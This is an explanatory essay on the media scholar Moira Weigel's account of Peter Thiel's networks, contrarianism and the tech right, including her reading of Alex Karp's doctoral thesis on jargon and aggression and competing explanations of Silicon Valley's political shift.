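# Moira Weigel on Peter Thiel and the rise of the tech right

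## Who is Moira Weigel, and what view of Silicon Valley does she dispute?

Moira Weigel is a media scholar and an assistant professor of comparative literature at Harvard University. Since 2020 she has argued that the American technology industry, which scholars had long called politically liberal, has a right-wing current. She focuses on the investor Peter Thiel and on Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that sells much of its software to governments. Weigel is more interested in the people Thiel connects than in what he believes.

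Weigel trained in comparative literature and film studies, working in German, French, Spanish and Mandarin, and took her doctorate at Yale. She used her German in her first text on the technology industry's right wing, a reading of a thesis that Karp wrote in that language. Before that she had published a history of dating, *Labor of Love* (2016). *Labor of Love* argued against the idea that phones and apps were killing romance, because courtship has always changed along with consumer capitalism.

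Weigel also co-founded *Logic*, a magazine about technology, and with the writer Ben Tarnoff she edited *Voices from the Valley* (2020), a book of long, anonymous interviews with people who work in Bay Area tech. They interviewed founders and Google engineers as well as cafeteria workers and in-house massage therapists. Her research at Harvard now has two strands. One covers online marketplaces such as Amazon and Alibaba and the merchants who depend on them. The other traces the exchange of ideas between critical theorists and computer scientists, with a focus on kinds of conservatism and nationalism that people often consider "antithetical to digital networks" but that are "increasingly prevalent in digital technology industries". (Critical theory is the social thought of the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and sociologists who wanted to expose domination in order to overcome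 it.) Her work on Thiel belongs to this second strand, in which she also studies talk-radio hosts and evangelical ministers.

### Thiel, Karp and Palantir

Thiel's parents moved from Frankfurt to Cleveland a year after his birth in 1967, and he spent part of his childhood in southern Africa. At Stanford in the 1980s he co-founded a conservative student paper, *The Stanford Review*. He started the payments company PayPal with the programmer Max Levchin in 1998, and in 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook, which made him extremely rich. *Zero to One*, his 2014 book of business advice, sold over three million copies. As Weigel recounts in The New Republic, most people outside the industry know him for paying for the lawsuit that bankrupted Gawker Media in 2016 and for speaking in support of Donald Trump at that year's Republican convention. In the 2022 elections he spent tens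 of millions of dollars on Republican candidates, according to the political writer Damon Linker. The best known were two of his former employees, Blake Masters, who lost, and JD Vance, who won a Senate seat in Ohio and is now vice president.

Karp was Thiel's classmate at Stanford law school and for a time his roommate. He earned a doctorate in social science at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2002, and Thiel then recruited him to run Palantir. Karp isn't obviously on the right. He backed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and has called himself a socialist and a neo-Marxist, which is unusual for a military contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still called himself a Democrat, though one who would disown the party if its progressive wing took over, and an "immigration skeptic". His book, *The Technological Republic*, opens with a warning that Silicon Valley has lost its sense of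 direction, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026).

Palantir, founded in 2003, takes its name from the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Thiel saw that government agencies needed better ways to clean up and combine their data on security threats. PayPal had already built software to track fraud in its payments, and Palantir's founders bet that similar software could track terrorists. The company's customers now include the US Army, police departments, health agencies and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations.

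### The liberal picture of Silicon Valley

Weigel began her 2020 essay on Karp with the view she meant to complicate. For decades, she wrote, writers on digital technology had described its politics as liberal or neoliberal, depending mostly on how critical they were. ("Neoliberal" here roughly means a politics that treats free competition in markets as the model for social life.) Part of the argument was that a computer network treats every user as an abstract equal, so race and gender become invisible and anyone can speak or trade directly with anyone else. Business scholars similarly argued that the Bay Area beat its rivals in Boston because its companies used flexible, short-term contracts and hired people who identified emotionally with their jobs.

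The other part was about the people. "The Californian Ideology" (1996), by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, is the classic text on them. It tried to explain how Silicon Valley combined the manners of the counterculture with free-market economics, which ought to have conflicted. Barbrook and Cameron argued that hostility to the state held the two together. The New Left of the 1960s had stood for social liberalism, and the technologists responded by reviving economic liberalism. A person could then combine a hippie's way of life with a yuppie's approach to making money, and resent the government on both counts.

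Fred Turner, a historian of media, traced the origins of the mixture in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). The book centers on Stewart Brand, a Stanford graduate who in the late 1960s started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes. Brand was good at bringing together people who would not otherwise have met. His circle included military and industrial research scientists, tinkerers and hobbyists, and it connected commune living with computing. The communards, whom Turner calls "New Communalists", had turned away from arguments over race, gender and class and put their hopes in empowering individuals and small groups. When the communes faded, Brand's circle transferred those hopes to online communities and found ways to charge for them. Friends and employees of Brand went on to build major parts of Amazon and Facebook, and Steve Jobs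 often named the catalogue as an inspiration for Apple.

Turner describes a counterculture that was less left-wing than its legend, because it turned away from issues of race and class. Weigel argues that he nonetheless kept the broad outline of Barbrook and Cameron's account. In a second book, published in 2013, he traced the belief that digital media are good for democracy back to mid-century critics of radio and cinema. Those critics feared that mass media made audiences obedient, so a medium that let audiences respond seemed like a solution. One of them was the Frankfurt School philosopher Theodor Adorno, whose work is also the starting point of Karp's thesis.

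Weigel accepts part of this view. She grants that Silicon Valley has long supported Democrats in national politics and that many of its chief executives still hold the mixed values of the Californian Ideology. According to Compact's *The Nerd Reich*, 80 percent of tech chief executives gave money to Clinton or allied groups in 2016, and the industry's employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. In a 2017 survey of 600 members of the tech elite, 8 percent said they had voted for him.

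Weigel disputes that the liberal picture is complete. The Californian Ideology combines social and economic liberalism, and she argues that the tension between them had grown. A technologist can continue to support free markets while giving up social tolerance. Thiel is her example of someone who never combined the two. He "was never a hippie", she writes, and his circle of early PayPal colleagues shared Brand's libertarian leanings and very little else. If she is right, the older scholarship described the majority well enough but had no category for a wealthy minority that was about to gain influence.

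### Signs of change after 2016

To show that something had shifted, Weigel lists cases from the years around Trump's first election. The most familiar is that of James Damore, a Google engineer who circulated a memo called "Google's Ideological Echo Chamber" in July 2017. Google fired him, and he then toured the right-wing speaking circuit. Brian Amerige, a Facebook engineer who had started a group for conservatives on the company's internal forum, left and did much the same. Arne Wilberg, a recruiter for Google and YouTube, sued in 2018, alleging that the company had fired him for opposing hiring practices that discriminated against white and Asian men. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, left Facebook in 2017 after conflicts with management over his support for Trump, according to later press reports. He has since claimed to speak for a silent majority of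 "tech conservatives". Trump and other Republicans cited cases like these as proof that the big platforms were biased against them and needed regulating.

These cases establish that the industry had dissenters and that a national audience was ready to hear them. But every one of these men was complaining about a liberal workplace, and the complaint makes little sense unless the workplace was mostly liberal. Luckey's claim of a silent majority is also hard to reconcile with the survey and donation figures from the same period.

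Some prominent figures in the alt-right, the loose and mostly online far-right movement of those years, were software engineers. In 2017 activists exposed "Mike Enoch", the founder of a neofascist blog, as a programmer named Michael Peinovich. Curtis Yarvin, who wrote a widely read blog in favour of ending democracy under the name Mencius Moldbug, had also worked as an engineer. White nationalist publishers boasted of their following in the tech industry too. Andrew Anglin, who ran the neo-Nazi site *The Daily Stormer*, told a reporter that his largest source of readers was Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, though he had a motive to make this up. Weigel says only that leaks from internal Google meetings to far-right outlets suggest "at least some truth" in such boasts. The leaks may be weak evidence even for that, because a single employee can leak a meeting.

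Thiel's own conduct is the best-established item on the list. Besides the convention speech, he gave $1.25 million in the final weeks of Trump's 2016 campaign and then served as the new administration's liaison to the technology companies. He later put at least $250,000 towards Trump's re-election and gave to Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator who sponsored several bills to regulate the tech platforms. One donor does not establish a trend, and the central part of Weigel's argument about Thiel is how she gets from him to a network.

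Most people would now call this the "tech right", meaning the investors, founders and engineers in the US technology industry who support right-wing politics. Weigel's phrase in 2020 was more tentative: "new right wing tendencies within the tech industry itself". She used it to distinguish her subject from the larger body of research on how right-wing movements use digital technology. The newer label covers much more. In The Argument's *The Tech Right's Origin Story*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun explains the industry's rightward turn through effective accelerationism, a movement for developing technology as fast as possible, and the feeling among parts of the tech elite that the Biden administration had betrayed them. Both came after Weigel's essay. An investor who moved right in 2023 because of a quarrel with regulators now counts as part of the tech right, but may have no connection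 to Thiel or to the campus politics Thiel grew up in.

People also disagree about how strong the word should be. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, reviewed two new books on the subject, including *Muskism*, by the historian Quinn Slobodian and Weigel's former co-editor Tarnoff. The Washington Examiner gave a piece about the same change a milder headline, *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade*.

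### What Weigel has written on the subject

Weigel has produced six main texts on the subject in about six years, including a podcast and a lecture. The first, *Palantir Goes to the Frankfurt School*, came out in the online edition of the journal *boundary 2* on July 10, 2020. It is a close reading of Karp's 129-page thesis, which, she wrote, no journalist or scholar had analysed before. She compares the thesis with his supervisor's work and the German debates of the time, and relies on press reports for her claims about the industry. The thesis is good evidence of what Karp was thinking in 2002, but much weaker evidence of how Palantir makes decisions, since the company did not exist yet.

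*The Making of Peter Thiel's Networks*, published next, in The New Republic and dated December 20, 2021, is Weigel's review of *The Contrarian* (2021), a biography of Thiel by the journalist Max Chafkin. The review explains why she thinks Thiel matters. Her contribution is the interpretation, since almost all the facts come from Chafkin, who never got Thiel to talk on the record. She gave a spoken version on March 10, 2022, in *How Peter Thiel Wields His Power in Silicon Valley*, an hour-long interview for the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. By then Thiel was funding the Masters and Vance campaigns, and the interview covered his move into backing Republican candidates as well as his history and network.

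The fourth text, *Hating Theory* (Weigel, 2023), has a proper data set, though not one about Silicon Valley. Weigel studied ten books published between 2020 and 2022 that claim to explain critical race theory to conservatives. (Critical race theory is a school of legal scholarship about racism built into American law.) She chose the books by sales, Amazon reviews, the standing of their authors and publishers, and the attention other conservatives paid them. She coded them for shared features, adding codes as she read and rechecking the earlier books. She also used a database of news stories to date the surge of interest in the topic. The books suit her question about conservative publishing, but she picked them for their influence, so they are not a random sample of what conservatives read. From this material she developed the idea of "hate-reading", interpreting a text in a way that defines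 the reader against it.

She brought that idea back to the technology industry in a lecture at Princeton on September 15, 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Hating Theory*, promised three case studies: exposés of "cultural Marxism" from the 1990s, the critical race theory explainers, and readings of theory by "prominent venture capitalists and CEOs in Silicon Valley". The abstract doesn't name the executives. The most recent item is "Hating Theory Today", a seventeen-page article in issue 195 of the journal *October* (2026).

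## How does Weigel explain Peter Thiel's influence?

Weigel argues in The New Republic that Thiel is powerful because he is "a node between several networks that were not previously densely connected". She means the conservative student movement of the 1980s, the engineers and investors around PayPal, and a rising faction of the Republican Party. Thiel belonged to all three, so he could act as what sociologists would call a broker, introducing people to each other and funding them.

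She offers this in place of the usual picture of Thiel as a genius. He didn't invent anything, and he isn't a celebrity chief executive like Steve Jobs or Elon Musk. He invests in other people's companies and mostly stays out of sight. Weigel doesn't think his philosophy matters much either. An intellectual air has helped his reputation, she grants, but professors who spend too long on his ideas let him choose the subject. (She had published her own close reading of Karp's thesis seventeen months earlier.)

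Weigel thinks Chafkin focused on the wrong question by repeatedly asking what Thiel really believes. The claim about networks and the theory of contrarianism that goes with it are her interpretation of Chafkin's reporting.

### The campus right

By the time Thiel reached Stanford in the mid-1980s, conservative donors were paying for a national network of student clubs, newspapers and conferences to counter liberal influence at universities. One of these donors, the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, gave grants to *The Stanford Review*, which Thiel co-founded in 1987. It also supported Dinesh D'Souza's paper at Dartmouth and Ann Coulter's at Cornell, and Coulter became a close friend of Thiel's. The *Review* also raised money by writing to wealthy alumni and presenting new courses on subjects like Black hair as a scandal, so its editors could see that outrage brought in donations.

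In 1995 Thiel and David Sacks, another *Review* alumnus, published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford. Its publisher was the Independent Institute, a conservative think tank in the Bay Area. The John M. Olin Foundation, which wanted to build up a "counter-intelligentsia", gave the institute $40,000 just to publicise the book. The institute helped place op-eds by Thiel and Sacks in *The Wall Street Journal* and *National Review*, and the two men appeared on Pat Robertson's television show and on right-wing radio. Thiel also handed out copies to passers-by from a giant stack near the student union.

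Thiel had institutions behind him from the start, so he was never the lone dissenter that the word "contrarian" suggests. D'Souza and Coulter had institutional backing too, but they became political commentators, while Thiel acquired a stake in Facebook. Weigel attributes the difference to Stanford, which sent its graduates to Silicon Valley. Only a golf course separated the campus from Sand Hill Road, where the venture capital firms had their offices.

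### PayPal and Founders Fund

Thiel kept lecturing at Stanford after starting his first hedge fund. In the summer of 1998, Max Levchin was spending his days in random classrooms there because his friend's apartment had no air conditioning. He wandered into a talk by Thiel, saw that almost nobody else had come, and decided it would be rude to fall asleep. They had breakfast the next morning and went on to found PayPal.

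In 2007 *Fortune* photographed PayPal's founders and early staff in gangster costume and called them "the PayPal Mafia". The picture included Sacks, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and one of the founders of YouTube. All but one of the people in it had gone to a university that Thiel or Levchin had attended. In 2005 members of the group had set up Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that made billions from starting and backing other companies.

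Weigel writes that Thiel's network came together in the "anti-identity politics" of the campus culture wars, which sets it apart from Stewart Brand's older network. That is true of Thiel and Sacks, but Hoffman doesn't fit as well. He was Thiel's running mate in student government, yet González's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* lists him among the investors who still support Democrats. Knowing Thiel could get someone money and introductions, but it didn't determine their politics. The group wasn't especially loyal either. While Musk was on his honeymoon, Thiel's allies removed him as PayPal's chief executive and put Thiel back in charge.

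### The alt-right and the Republicans

Thiel came to the alt-right through Chuck Johnson, a student who was becoming known in conservative circles. They met at a Claremont Institute conference in 2010. Johnson later wrote for Breitbart, the right-wing news site. In 2016 he introduced Thiel to Milo Yiannopoulos, Breitbart's technology editor, and to the founder of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. Johnson also secured Thiel's place as a Trump delegate at the Republican convention. After James Damore's memo about Google in 2017, Johnson hosted Damore and other unhappy Google employees at Thiel's house.

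Thiel also had more conventional contacts. He gave $300,000 to Josh Hawley's 2016 campaign for Missouri attorney general and then donated to his Senate campaign. Hawley had once written for *The Stanford Review*. According to Chafkin, Steve Bannon, who ran Breitbart, became Thiel's main link to the Trump White House.

Hawley is a good example for Weigel because his case connects the student paper and the technology money to a career in the Republican Party. Johnson is a harder one, because in nearly all of these stories he makes the introductions and Thiel is one of the people he introduces. If a node is someone who connects separate groups, Johnson fits the description at least as well as Thiel. But unlike Johnson, Thiel could provide money after the introductions, so wealth may explain more here than position in the network does.

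### Why contrarianism is safer than it looks

Weigel's other main idea is that contrarianism, or taking positions against prevailing opinion, works the same way in the media as in venture capital. In both, she argues, people admire the contrarian for taking risks, though he has mostly avoided them.

A venture capitalist buys shares in young companies, most of which fail. He can lose only what he put into each one, but his possible gain has no limit. Weigel describes an investor who is wrong in 99 bets out of 100 and still comes out ahead. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. If 99 go to zero and the last returns 150 times the stake, the fund has turned $100 million into $150 million. If the last returned only 50 times the stake, an excellent result for most investments, the fund would lose half its money. So the investor has good reason to prefer outlandish ideas that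 would bring enormous returns if they worked.

Thiel's investment in Facebook, usually put at $500,000, is a real example. He made it in 2004, before Founders Fund existed. A stake of that size has to grow 200-fold to pay for a $100 million portfolio of failures, and Facebook did far better than that. Thiel had invested so early that it hardly mattered that his judgement of the company was not very good. He sold much of his stock at $20 a share soon after Facebook went public in 2012, and by March 2021 the shares were trading at $300.

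Weigel thinks a campus provocateur is in a similar position. When he publishes something outrageous, usually the classmates who disliked him still dislike him and little else happens. Occasionally, a stunt gets national attention and launches his career. As a law student, Thiel's friend Keith Rabois shouted homophobic abuse outside a Stanford staff member's room to make a point about free speech. The backlash led him to leave Stanford for Harvard, and he later joined PayPal.

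Munn (2025), in *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance*, applies the same reasoning to Thiel's support for Trump in 2016. Thiel backed a candidate he thought had an even chance of winning. His opinions had already alienated progressives in Silicon Valley, so he had little goodwill left to lose.

Comparing a provocateur to an investor has a weakness, because an investor spreads his money over many companies, while a provocateur has only one reputation, and every failure damages it. His losses stay small when he has support to fall back on. Damore was an employee, and Google fired him, whereas Thiel had donors behind him when he was young and a fortune later. Contrarianism carries little risk for people whose networks will help them if they fail, which supports Weigel's argument about networks better than her argument about the media.

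She also argues that hostile profiles help Thiel, who once said he would "rather be seen as evil than incompetent". Her main example is an April 2018 Bloomberg headline, "Palantir knows everything about you", which she wrongly dates to the company's stock market listing in 2020. The headline read as a warning, but it made the company sound more capable than it was. Weigel says this "cannot have hurt" Palantir's valuation, which passed $40 billion by January 2021. In 2016, Thiel's own Founders Fund had valued the company at 40 percent less than its official $20 billion. But Palantir also won a large Army contract and several pandemic contracts between those two valuations, so it is impossible to tell how much the headline added.

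Weigel's better example is Thiel's taxes. In 2021 ProPublica revealed that he had sheltered billions of dollars in a retirement account designed for middle-class savers. Within days *The Wall Street Journal* explained to readers how to do something similar. Still, Thiel doesn't seem to welcome all bad publicity, since he later distanced himself from Clearview AI.

### Vance and Sacks

When Weigel's review came out, JD Vance was a Senate candidate and David Sacks was a private investor. Both have since held senior positions under Trump, so her argument can be checked against events that happened after she published it.

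Vance clearly made the kind of move from venture capital into Republican politics that Weigel described. He worked at Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, and Munn reports that Thiel then put $15 million into his 2022 Senate race. Two years later he was vice president-elect. But Blake Masters, who had written *Zero to One* with Thiel and also received his money in 2022, lost his race. Vance also needed Trump to choose him as a running mate.

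Vance's own account fits Weigel's explanation less well. He has called a talk that Thiel gave at Yale Law School "the most significant moment" of his time there, and Munn hears Thiel's ideas about technological stagnation in Vance's speeches. If so, Thiel's ideas mattered to Vance before Thiel's money did. Weigel allows that these ideas can act as "social glue" between people, but that is a bigger concession than she suggests.

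Sacks has been involved in more of the network than anyone except Thiel. He wrote for *The Stanford Review*, co-wrote *The Diversity Myth* and worked at PayPal. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, and that December Trump made him the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024).

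Reuters reported on March 26, 2026 that David Sacks was stepping down as AI and crypto czar. Mitchell (2026) explains in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that the post limited him to 130 days of service, though he had not served them consecutively. He now co-chairs the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology with Michael Kratsios, whom Thiel had recommended for a job in the first Trump administration.

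The council can only make recommendations, and other people have taken over AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes eight months in which Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, ran it. On October 4 Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as head of a new AI task force, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026).

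Sacks has strongly opposed calls from AI companies for the government to coordinate a slowdown. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation are senior executives at Sacks's firm. The third appears to be a fundraiser who looks after Vance's donors. The firm says that it has no involvement in the group and that its employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but the money never appeared.

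If Hashim is right, people around Sacks and Vance now work together without needing Thiel. Thiel's influence could still explain how the network began, but he would be less important to how it runs today.

### What would count against calling someone a "node"?

Links between powerful Americans are easy to find, so a claim of influence that any link can support is weak. Clayton, for instance, spent many years at Sullivan & Cromwell, the New York law firm where Thiel worked after law school. Nobody would take this as evidence that Thiel influences the new task force, but if Clayton had written for *The Stanford Review*, the same sort of link would look like confirmation.

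Weigel's claim that the networks were not densely connected before Thiel can be tested. It would count against her if technology investors and Republican activists already knew one another well in the 1990s, if several other people also connected these groups, or if the people Thiel introduced did nothing they wouldn't have done anyway. A proper test would map the ties at different dates and check how many disappear when Thiel is removed. Her claim is plausible, and the cases of Hawley and Vance make it more so, but she describes only Thiel's contacts and doesn't map the ties this way or compare him with other rich donors.

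The network also can't explain by itself why so many prominent investors came out for Trump in 2024, because nearly all of it was in place by 2016, when most of the industry backed Hillary Clinton. It may explain who was ready when those investors came out for him, since Sacks had a guest list and Vance knew the donors.

### Other explanations of the move to the right

The explanation that best fits the timing is that the Biden administration was to blame. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, attributes this explanation to Jasmine Sun, Kelsey Piper and Noah Smith, among others. On this account, Democrats gave up on market liberalism and greatly expanded antitrust enforcement, and so alienated people who were socially liberal but disliked being told what to do.

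The investor Marc Andreessen tells much the same story about himself. In May 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz met White House staff and came away believing that a re-elected Biden would pick two or three big technology firms and regulate them in the interest of national security. González quotes them telling each other in the parking lot, "Yep, we're for Trump." Andreessen had supported Democrats for years, so his politics did change. But he is explaining that change after the fact, and he also complains at length about radical young graduates, whose emergence he dates to 2013.

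McGillis accepts this explanation for Andreessen and Horowitz but thinks the break began earlier. For some technologists, he argues, populism is "the whole point" and not something they accept in exchange for deregulation. He cites an email from January 2020, a year before Biden took office, in which Thiel wrote of a "broken generational compact". The email is good evidence about Thiel, but nobody thinks Biden converted him. McGillis does establish that people in the tech right have different histories. Weigel's network explains Vance and Sacks well, while Biden's policies better explain Andreessen.

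Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, denies that the industry as a whole has changed. In *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), an interview on the podcast Straight White American Jesus, he describes a small class of billionaires reacting against the demands for accountability that came with MeToo and Black Lives Matter. This fits Andreessen's complaints about his juniors, but it can't fully explain Thiel, who was already fighting these battles in 1987. González adds a less ideological explanation, that most technology executives who moved towards Trump did so out of opportunism or fear.

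Paris Marx, who interviewed Weigel on Tech Won't Save Us about her review, takes nearly the opposite view to Daub. He argues in Jacobin's *Peter Thiel Embodies Silicon Valley’s Conservative Past and Dystopian Future* that Thiel was never an outlier and is the industry's "fullest embodiment". Marx begins with the December 2016 meeting at Trump Tower, where technology executives who had opposed Trump came to make peace with him. Weigel mentions the same meeting because Thiel brokered it. If Marx is right, the executives would have made peace with Trump even without Thiel's help.

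The best evidence on whether Thiel was typical comes from a survey taken two months after that meeting. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16 percent) replied, and the researchers left out 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. They scored answers from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal) and averaged the scores within four policy areas.

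Of the entrepreneurs, 75.2 percent had supported Clinton and 8.8 percent Trump. They were as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues, and 82 percent wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But Broockman and colleagues found that the entrepreneurs' views on regulation resembled those of Republican donors.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain this, as an experiment within the survey showed. The researchers asked some people whether Uber should charge more when demand is high, and others whether florists should charge more on holidays. Malhotra says in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020) that the public split about evenly on both questions, while nearly all the entrepreneurs approved of the higher prices in both cases, although they had nothing to gain from more expensive flowers.

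These figures are nearly ten years old and describe founders in general, so they can't establish what a few billionaires think. They also don't cover who knew whom. But they are hard to reconcile with Marx's view, except on regulation, where Thiel was typical. They also lend some support to the explanation based on Biden's policies, because they show that regulation divided founders from Democrats years before their alliance broke down.

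Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* records that Malhotra had presented the survey as a way to predict whether these entrepreneurs would try to change the Democratic Party from inside or leave it. He expected them to stay and pull the party to the right on regulation. Some of the richest men in the industry left instead, but by González's figures, seven in ten of the region's tech workers did not vote for Trump in 2024.

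## What ideas does Weigel say Thiel and Karp share?

In her 2020 essay on Karp's doctoral thesis, Weigel concludes that Thiel and Karp both regard the desire to commit violence as "a constant, founding fact of human life". She reached this conclusion by asking why Thiel, who has attacked the academic left since he was a student, chose a self-described neo-Marxist to run Palantir.

Much of the American right sees critical theory as the enemy. "Cultural Marxism", as right-wing writers use the phrase, is a conspiracy theory in which the Frankfurt School planned to destroy Western culture from within its institutions. Weigel attributes the current version mainly to William S. Lind, a conservative activist who promoted it in the late 1990s, including at Holocaust denial conferences. In Lind's story, the First World War embarrassed Marxists because the workers of different countries fought each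 other instead of uniting. The Marxists then decided to attack culture, and continued doing so at American universities after fleeing the Nazis. Most of the thinkers Lind blames were Jewish, and the story echoes Nazi propaganda.

By 2017 the conspiracy theory of cultural Marxism had reached Silicon Valley. James Damore presented a version of it as fact in the endnotes to his Google memo, and Brian Amerige called his group at Facebook "Resisting Cultural Marxism". Weigel describes Thiel as a prominent opponent of cultural Marxism too, but she cites only his complaints about political correctness and multiculturalism. He may not believe the conspiracy theory, which would make his choice of Karp less surprising, but still surprising.

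### Who taught Karp?

Jürgen Habermas, the best-known philosopher of the Frankfurt School's second generation, did not supervise Karp's thesis, though technology journalists have often written that he did. The title page of the thesis, *Aggression in der Lebenswelt* ("Aggression in the Life-World", 2002), lists the examiners as Karola Brede, a social psychologist, and her colleague Hans-Joachim Busch. The life-world is the everyday social world that people take for granted. Vincent's *All your data belongs to us* (2025), a New Statesman review of Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, reports that Habermas turned down a request to be the second reader. Karp maintains that Habermas was his adviser for a while. According to Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026), their falling-out ended with a three-page letter in which Habermas harshly criticized Karp's proposal.

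The mistake matters because Habermas had largely lost interest in psychoanalysis by then, while Brede had worked since 1967 at the Sigmund Freud Institute in Frankfurt. Scholars there had been arguing about aggression for decades. The argument was political in West Germany because, if everyone is born with a drive to destroy, Nazi crimes were an extreme case of something universal. Some Germans thought this idea helped explain the crimes, and others thought it excused them. Brede believed that Habermas had underrated unconscious aggression as a social force. Karp took up her subject, and in 1997 he and Brede published an article on Nazi antisemitism.

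### From Adorno's jargon to Karp's

Karp took his main concept, jargon, from Theodor Adorno's *The Jargon of Authenticity*, which attacked the vocabulary of Germany's existentialists, above all Martin Heidegger's. The existentialists favoured words like "authenticity", "encounter" and "commission", which sounded deeply personal although everyone in the movement used the same ones. Adorno used "jargon" to mean language that seems to express authentic experience but presents historical domination as a fixed part of human life. Weigel gives the example of housing. People can lose their jobs and then their homes because of how an economy works, but Heidegger wrote that mortals must first learn to dwell, which turned the risk of homelessness into part of being human, and so into something nobody can protest against.

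Karp admired the observation but disliked Adorno's method, complaining that Adorno's concept was not really a concept but a "reservoir for collecting Adorno-poetry". Karp wanted something that a sociologist could apply to a new case, so he turned to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons combined Émile Durkheim's explanation of how societies develop norms with Sigmund Freud's explanation of how individuals absorb them, and described culture as the place where personality and society meet.

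Karp has two objections to Parsons's account of aggression. Parsons treats aggression as a secondary effect of people not getting what they want, whereas Karp thinks a drive towards destruction is at least as basic as the desire for pleasure. Parsons also defines aggression as a breach of social norms, which fits an ordinary assault but doesn't fit Nazi Germany, where aggression became the norm.

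Karp uses the concept of jargon to fill the gap. He starts by observing that some statements relieve people's drives because they are obviously irrational. They let a speaker express a wish that his culture's norms forbid while professing loyalty to those norms, and nobody punishes him for it. Weigel concentrates on what Karp calls jargon's "double function". It lets people acknowledge the forces that oppress them and helps them live with those forces by treating them as eternal. Jargon also marks its speakers as members of a group and keeps other people out, and Karp sees in this an unconscious aggression that helps hold the group together. He doesn't think the members are simply faking, and he sees jargon as a "dishonest answer to an honest longing" for community.

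### The Walser speech

Karp had trouble finding an example. He wrote a long essay on *Martha*, a Rainer Werner Fassbinder film about a woman with a sadistic husband, but the husband's brutality distracted people from the language. He also considered using a psychoanalytic patient. Then in October 1998 the novelist Martin Walser accepted the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in St. Paul's Church in Frankfurt. Walser called the public culture of Holocaust remembrance a "moral cudgel" and said conscience should be a private matter. The audience gave him a standing ovation, but Ignatz Bubis, president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, did not join in, and the next day he called the speech "intellectual arson".

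Brede and Karp analysed the speech in similar ways. Brede concluded that Walser had taken the side of antisemites, because the "we Germans" he spoke for left out German Jews. Karp also followed the pronouns, noting that Walser began by describing himself in the third person, as the man chosen for the prize, and then moved to "we". Walser referred vaguely to intellectuals who made everyone feel guilty, so that his listeners felt under attack and could think of hitting back as self-defence. Karp thought critics who asked which intellectuals he meant had missed the point, because the speech worked through its form and didn't need to convince anyone.

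Unlike Brede, Karp gives no moral verdict. He ends by saying that Walser probably didn't understand the meaning of his own speech, and that Walser persuaded his listeners that "these taboos should never have existed". Weigel finds the lack of a verdict striking in a writer descended from German Jews. But she notes that Karp was working in a second language and may have been in a hurry, and she allows that these mundane explanations "may be the most plausible". The two other theses that the sociology department accepted that year were more than twice as long.

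Karp's introduction makes the ending seem less cold. In it, he says that Walser's claim that someone was forcing him to think constantly about the mass murder is "simply false", and that his sense of persecution has no basis. He also says that jargon can unite a group at the expense of the people it excludes. These are factual rather than moral judgements, so Weigel's description still stands, but they make clear that Karp was not on Walser's side. Karp also anticipates Weigel's main criticism, warning that anyone who gives up Adorno's premises risks losing the critical force that went with them.

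### Violence, by way of Freud and Girard

Weigel thinks Karp kept the Frankfurt School's concepts but dropped its aim of emancipation. Adorno analyzed jargon so that people could deal with the real needs behind it, while Karp wanted to know how it worked. Marx himself had "all but disappeared". A neo-Marxist of this kind has no particular reason to quarrel with a nationalist. Weigel also finds it ironic that Karp explained jargon by timeless drives, since Adorno had criticized Heidegger for making historical conditions look eternal.

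This sets Karp apart from the conspiracy theorists. The historian Martin Jay and the literary scholar Andreas Huyssen have argued that the far right is obsessed with critical theory because it projects its own destructive wishes onto the theory. Weigel thinks Karp took the parts of critical theory he could use, rather than projecting anything onto it.

Thiel's ideas in this comparison come from René Girard, a French theorist he studied with at Stanford. In Girard's mimetic theory, people learn what to want by copying one another. Two people who copy each other's desires end up wanting the same thing and become rivals, and the rivalry also spreads by imitation. A group close to general violence can save itself by turning on a single victim, the scapegoat, whose death or expulsion restores peace. The rest of the group believes the victim really was to blame. In 2006 Thiel's foundation set up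 an institute, Imitatio, to promote Girard's work.

Karp and Girard both say that a group can hold together by turning on an outsider, and that its members don't realise what they are doing. But Weigel's larger claim, that both men treat the desire for violence as a founding fact, fits Girard badly, because he derives violence from imitation. Karp's first complaint about Parsons was that Parsons derived aggression from something else, so Girard is closer to Parsons than to Karp on this question.

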